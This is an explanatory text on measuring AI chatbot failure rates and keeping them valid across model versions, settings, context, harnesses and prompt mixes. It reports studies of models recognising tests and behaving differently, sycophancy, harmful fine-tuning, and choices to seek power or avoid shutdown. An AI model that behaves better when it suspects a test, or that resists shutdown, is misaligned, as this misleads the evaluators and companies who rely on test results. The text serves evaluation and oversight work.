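A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text before it. If the prompt, the context (the instructions and any earlier conversation), the model version and the settings are all fixed, these probabilities define a distribution of outputs. The model then has a definite failure rate for those conditions, written P(failure | condition). But customers use a chatbot under many different conditions, so a single rate for the chatbot also requires a distribution over the conditions:

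overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(failure | condition)

Suppose an invented model fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of hostile ones.

| Share of requests that are hostile | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 10.5% |

The model is the same in every row. A safety test in which half the prompts are hostile would report 10.5%, while a company with few hostile customers would see 1.2%, and both figures would be correct.

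Readers can reweight the two conditional rates for their own mix of requests, as they can with class scores, but only while those rates stay the same. If something the evaluator didn't record changes, such as the model version or the earlier conversation, the rates can change too, and the company then needs a new test.

### Repeated requests and silent updates

At a temperature of 0, a model always chooses the most likely next word, but identical requests can still produce different answers. Computers round the results of long calculations, and the rounding can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

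Variation of this kind is answer noise if it changes from one request to the next. A difference between servers that lasts for a whole test is worse, because every answer in the test shares it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University found that results for an unchanged model at a temperature of 0.7 varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. This is weak evidence of a server effect, because two runs on one server typically differed by about as much.

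A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An older study tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023 and also found large changes on several tasks. According to Kaplan, none of these studies reports the smallest change it could have detected, so a finding of no change would have been hard to interpret.

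### An instrument for detecting drift

Kaplan's instrument is meant to supply this missing information. It asks a model 30 questions about a disposition, each in six wordings, and a judge model decides whether each answer is aligned. One set of questions tests self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources that its task doesn't require. The method has four parts:

- A null test compares two independent runs of the same model, whose true difference is zero.
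- A positive control uses models that the researcher has deliberately changed, to check that the instrument detects a real shift.
- A breakdown of the noise separates the judge's inconsistency from the tested model's own variability.
- An equivalence bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval for a difference. It shows how large a change could remain undetected.

In the null test on self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions of the models, the number expected by chance. For the positive control, Kaplan fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Kaplan compared the resulting models with a copy trained only on correct answers, because further training can change a model even if the new data are harmless.

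The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same trained models with this feature on and off.

| Share of harmful advice in training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

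With reasoning on, the equivalence bound for the model trained on 75% harmful advice was 3 points, so an evaluator could reasonably have reported that harmful training had made no important difference. The same model was 30 points less aligned with reasoning off. The first result was correct only for the setting with reasoning on, and companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5.

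The instrument's precision depends on the model. With 30 questions, the smallest drift it could detect was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering and gave aligned answers about 95% of the time. With reasoning off, or with a second model whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable drift was about 6.5 to 11 points. A better judge would hardly help, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

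A judge's constant bias cancels out here, as in any comparison of two systems, but the judge will still miss a change that only affects behaviour it can't detect. An average over many dispositions can also hide changes in individual ones. In Kaplan's pilot, the overall score across seven dimensions didn't change, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight clearly did.

The study shows that the method can detect drift in two small models that Kaplan changed on purpose, but not how often commercial models drift. Kaplan also used 5 points as a reference limit for "no effect" but didn't set it before taking the measurements. A company should set its own limit in advance, based on how large a change would matter to its customers.

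### Earlier conversation

Rewording a question can change a result, as the five question formats in Hung's study showed. The conversation before the question can also change the result. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, saw someone else's conflicting opinion and answered again. The researchers recorded how often it changed its answer.

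Each model also completed a questionnaire about its intentions, for example whether it intended to judge independently. In one version of the experiment, the questionnaire came before the task in the same conversation, and in the other, the two were in separate conversations. The researchers repeated both versions under 54 matching conditions, varying the temperature, random seed, system instructions and questionnaire.

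If sycophancy were a stable property under each condition, the two sets of results would correlate strongly. Across models, the average correlation was −0.02, and it was −0.96 for Qwen3 235B, −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.89 for DeepSeek V3.1. In an invented example with three conditions, the figures show how often a model changes its answer:

| Condition | Questionnaire in another conversation | Questionnaire in the same conversation |
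|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% |

The correlation is −1, yet the average is 20% in both columns. The strong negative correlations therefore mean that the order of the conditions reversed, not that the models became less sycophantic over time or that the change was large. Half the conditions used a questionnaire about independent judgement and half used one about deferring to others, so a single difference between these two groups could account for much of the correlation.

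Other results support the idea that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour. Models' stated intentions correlated with their sycophancy at 0.47 when both were measured in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when they were measured in separate ones. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that models tend to adopt a policy they have just been asked to evaluate. On a test of implicit bias, however, the results with and without the earlier questionnaire correlated at 0.98. None of the 11 models is a current flagship, so the figures may not apply to the newest systems.

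Earlier conversation doesn't always change the measured behaviour. Before each question, Kaplan placed 100 exchanges in which Qwen appeared to give harmful medical advice. Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its score after 100 exchanges with correct advice. However, Qwen left 55 of 790 questions unanswered after the harmful examples and none after the correct ones. The score covered only answered questions, so the company would miss this effect unless it reported the unanswered ones separately.

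### The same model in different software

Memory and tools can matter even more on long tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the model has to discover by playing. The score measures how efficiently the model solves them compared with people. The software that connects the model to the games, called a harness, determines what the model remembers between moves.

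In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
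| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. Changing only the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The effect of effort also depends on the harness, since going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. Evaluators who tested only one harness would therefore reach very different conclusions about the value of reasoning, depending on which one they used.

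OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed the conversation. The official harness had discarded the private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation became too long, so the model had to work out much of each game again at every move.

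Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a lead of 92 points, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra leads by 55 points.

Neither harness gives the only correct score. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's features. OpenAI recommends its own settings because they match its products, though it also benefits from the higher scores. A company that builds Astra into its own software has to test the two together, as with the scaffolds in Gringras's study.

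### When a model recognises a test

A test can use the same software and the same kinds of request as real customers do and still give the wrong rate, if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Suppose that a model fails at one rate when it believes it is being tested and at another when it doesn't. By the formula at the start of this section,

rate in use − rate in test = (share of tests it takes for tests − share of real use it takes for tests) × (failure rate when it suspects no test − failure rate when it suspects one)

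In a hypothetical example, a model classifies 80% of test scenarios and 10% of real conversations as tests. It fails 1% of the time when it classifies a conversation as a test and 6% of the time otherwise. The measured failure rate is therefore 2.0%, but the rate in real use is 5.5%. This 3.5-point difference is the 70-point gap in how often the model classifies conversations as tests, multiplied by the 5-point gap in failure rates. Adding more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

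The bias disappears if either factor is zero. The second factor can also be negative, because a model might behave worse when it believes its actions have no real consequences.

There is good evidence that the first factor can be large. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts mixed with 333 real conversations and asked which was which. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where random guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

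These figures depend partly on the material. Which model had written the answers in a real conversation accounted for 11% of the variance in how test-like the conversation appeared, and every model judged conversations with answers by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so the results show what a model can recognise when prompted, but not how often it considers whether it is being tested when unprompted, or whether doing so changes its behaviour.

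Models' unprompted remarks about being tested are much rarer in some studies than in others. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found an extremely low rate, though it warns that models may recognise a test without mentioning it.

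Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such unspoken recognition inside six open models. They compared each model's internal activity when it was told it was talking to a real user with its activity when told it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference also separated real conversations from benchmark questions, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. Benchmark questions and real conversations also differ in style, so the signal may reflect style as well as recognition of a test.

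The evidence on the second factor is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one from 2025, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, changing a model's internal sense of being tested affected its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A 2026 experiment on open reasoning models found that adding or removing such thoughts had at most a small effect on their answers.

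*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes a case where behaving differently in tests would make a model look safer than it is. When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention tests, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognising a test and behaving differently in it were only weakly related in open models, though it examined the change in behaviour closely in only one of them.

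If a model often recognises that it is being tested, that is therefore a reason to doubt a good test result, but it doesn't show how wrong the result is. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A company can estimate the error more directly by comparing its test results with failures in a sample of real conversations, if it can match the kinds of request in the two.

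### What no failures in 1,000 trials rules out

Suppose a chatbot completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.30%

For large tests, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials. With 1,000 trials, it is 0.3%, which is still high for a widely used chatbot because that rate would mean 300 failures in 100,000 conversations. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, scored by a judge that would have detected a failure if one had occurred.

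The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 990 of the 1,000 trials were ordinary requests and 10 were hostile, the upper bound for hostile requests alone would be 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Repeated answers to the same scenario don't count as independent trials, so if the company ran 100 scenarios ten times each, the bound could be as high as 3%.

### Forecasting failures that the test didn't produce

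A pass-or-fail result does not distinguish a prompt that could never cause a failure from one that causes a failure once in 1,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures in much larger samples. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that prompt shows the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

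In an invented example, the company tests 1,000 prompts. Only one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000 (10^−6), and only one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). A tenfold increase in the number of prompts has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase reduces it by another third:

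| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into the score −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high. They extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 to estimate the score of the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, then convert that score back into a probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, justifies the straight line for many kinds of distribution but not all.

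The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

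Some misses were very large, since the average error was a factor of about 50. To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of harmful instructions in general. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

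Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the harder case, where no instruction in the test had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. A company would most need a forecast in this case.

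The overall risk of failure can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to cause one, just as it can when one attacker tries repeatedly. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This assumption fails when attackers learn from earlier refusals or customers start to use the chatbot for something new. The forecast also relies on only ten scores, so another test set could give a different line, and even those ten may not be extreme enough to show the true pattern. The experiments increased the number of prompts by up to a thousandfold, so a forecast for billions of requests would go far beyond them.

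### How to keep a measured rate useful

A measurement can be useful even if the model behaves differently under other conditions. In the first example, 1% is a valid failure rate for ordinary requests and 20% for hostile ones, and the company can use both as long as the conditions behind them hold. But no list of conditions is ever complete. A report on Qwen that omitted its reasoning setting, or one on Astra that omitted its harness, would have looked complete but left out a difference of 30 points or more.

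The company can reduce this risk by recording the conditions that are known to matter and repeating the test when one of them changes.

| Condition | What to record | When to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and test date | After every announced update, and regularly in case of unannounced ones |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and length limit, and treatment of unfinished answers | When any setting changes |
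| Context | Instructions, earlier messages and stored memories | When the chatbot gets new instructions or a memory |
| Software | Tools, harness version and what it carries over between steps | When the software changes |
| Prompts | Source, date and share of each kind of request | When customers' requests change |
| Judge | Version and instructions | When either changes, by scoring the stored outputs again |

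The company needs a fixed set of prompts for regular reruns. It should run this set twice at the start, because the difference between the two runs shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. If it then tests every week at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms a year from an unchanged chatbot. It can avoid acting on most of them by repeating the test after each alarm.

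A fixed set of prompts can't detect changes in what customers ask for. If hostile requests rise from 1% to 10% of use in the first example, the overall failure rate rises from 1.2% to 2.9%, while the results on the fixed set stay the same. The company therefore also has to sample real conversations, count each kind of request and score the answers. If failures rise for one kind of request in real use but not in the test, those requests may have become harder, or the model may be behaving differently in the test because it detects that it is being tested.
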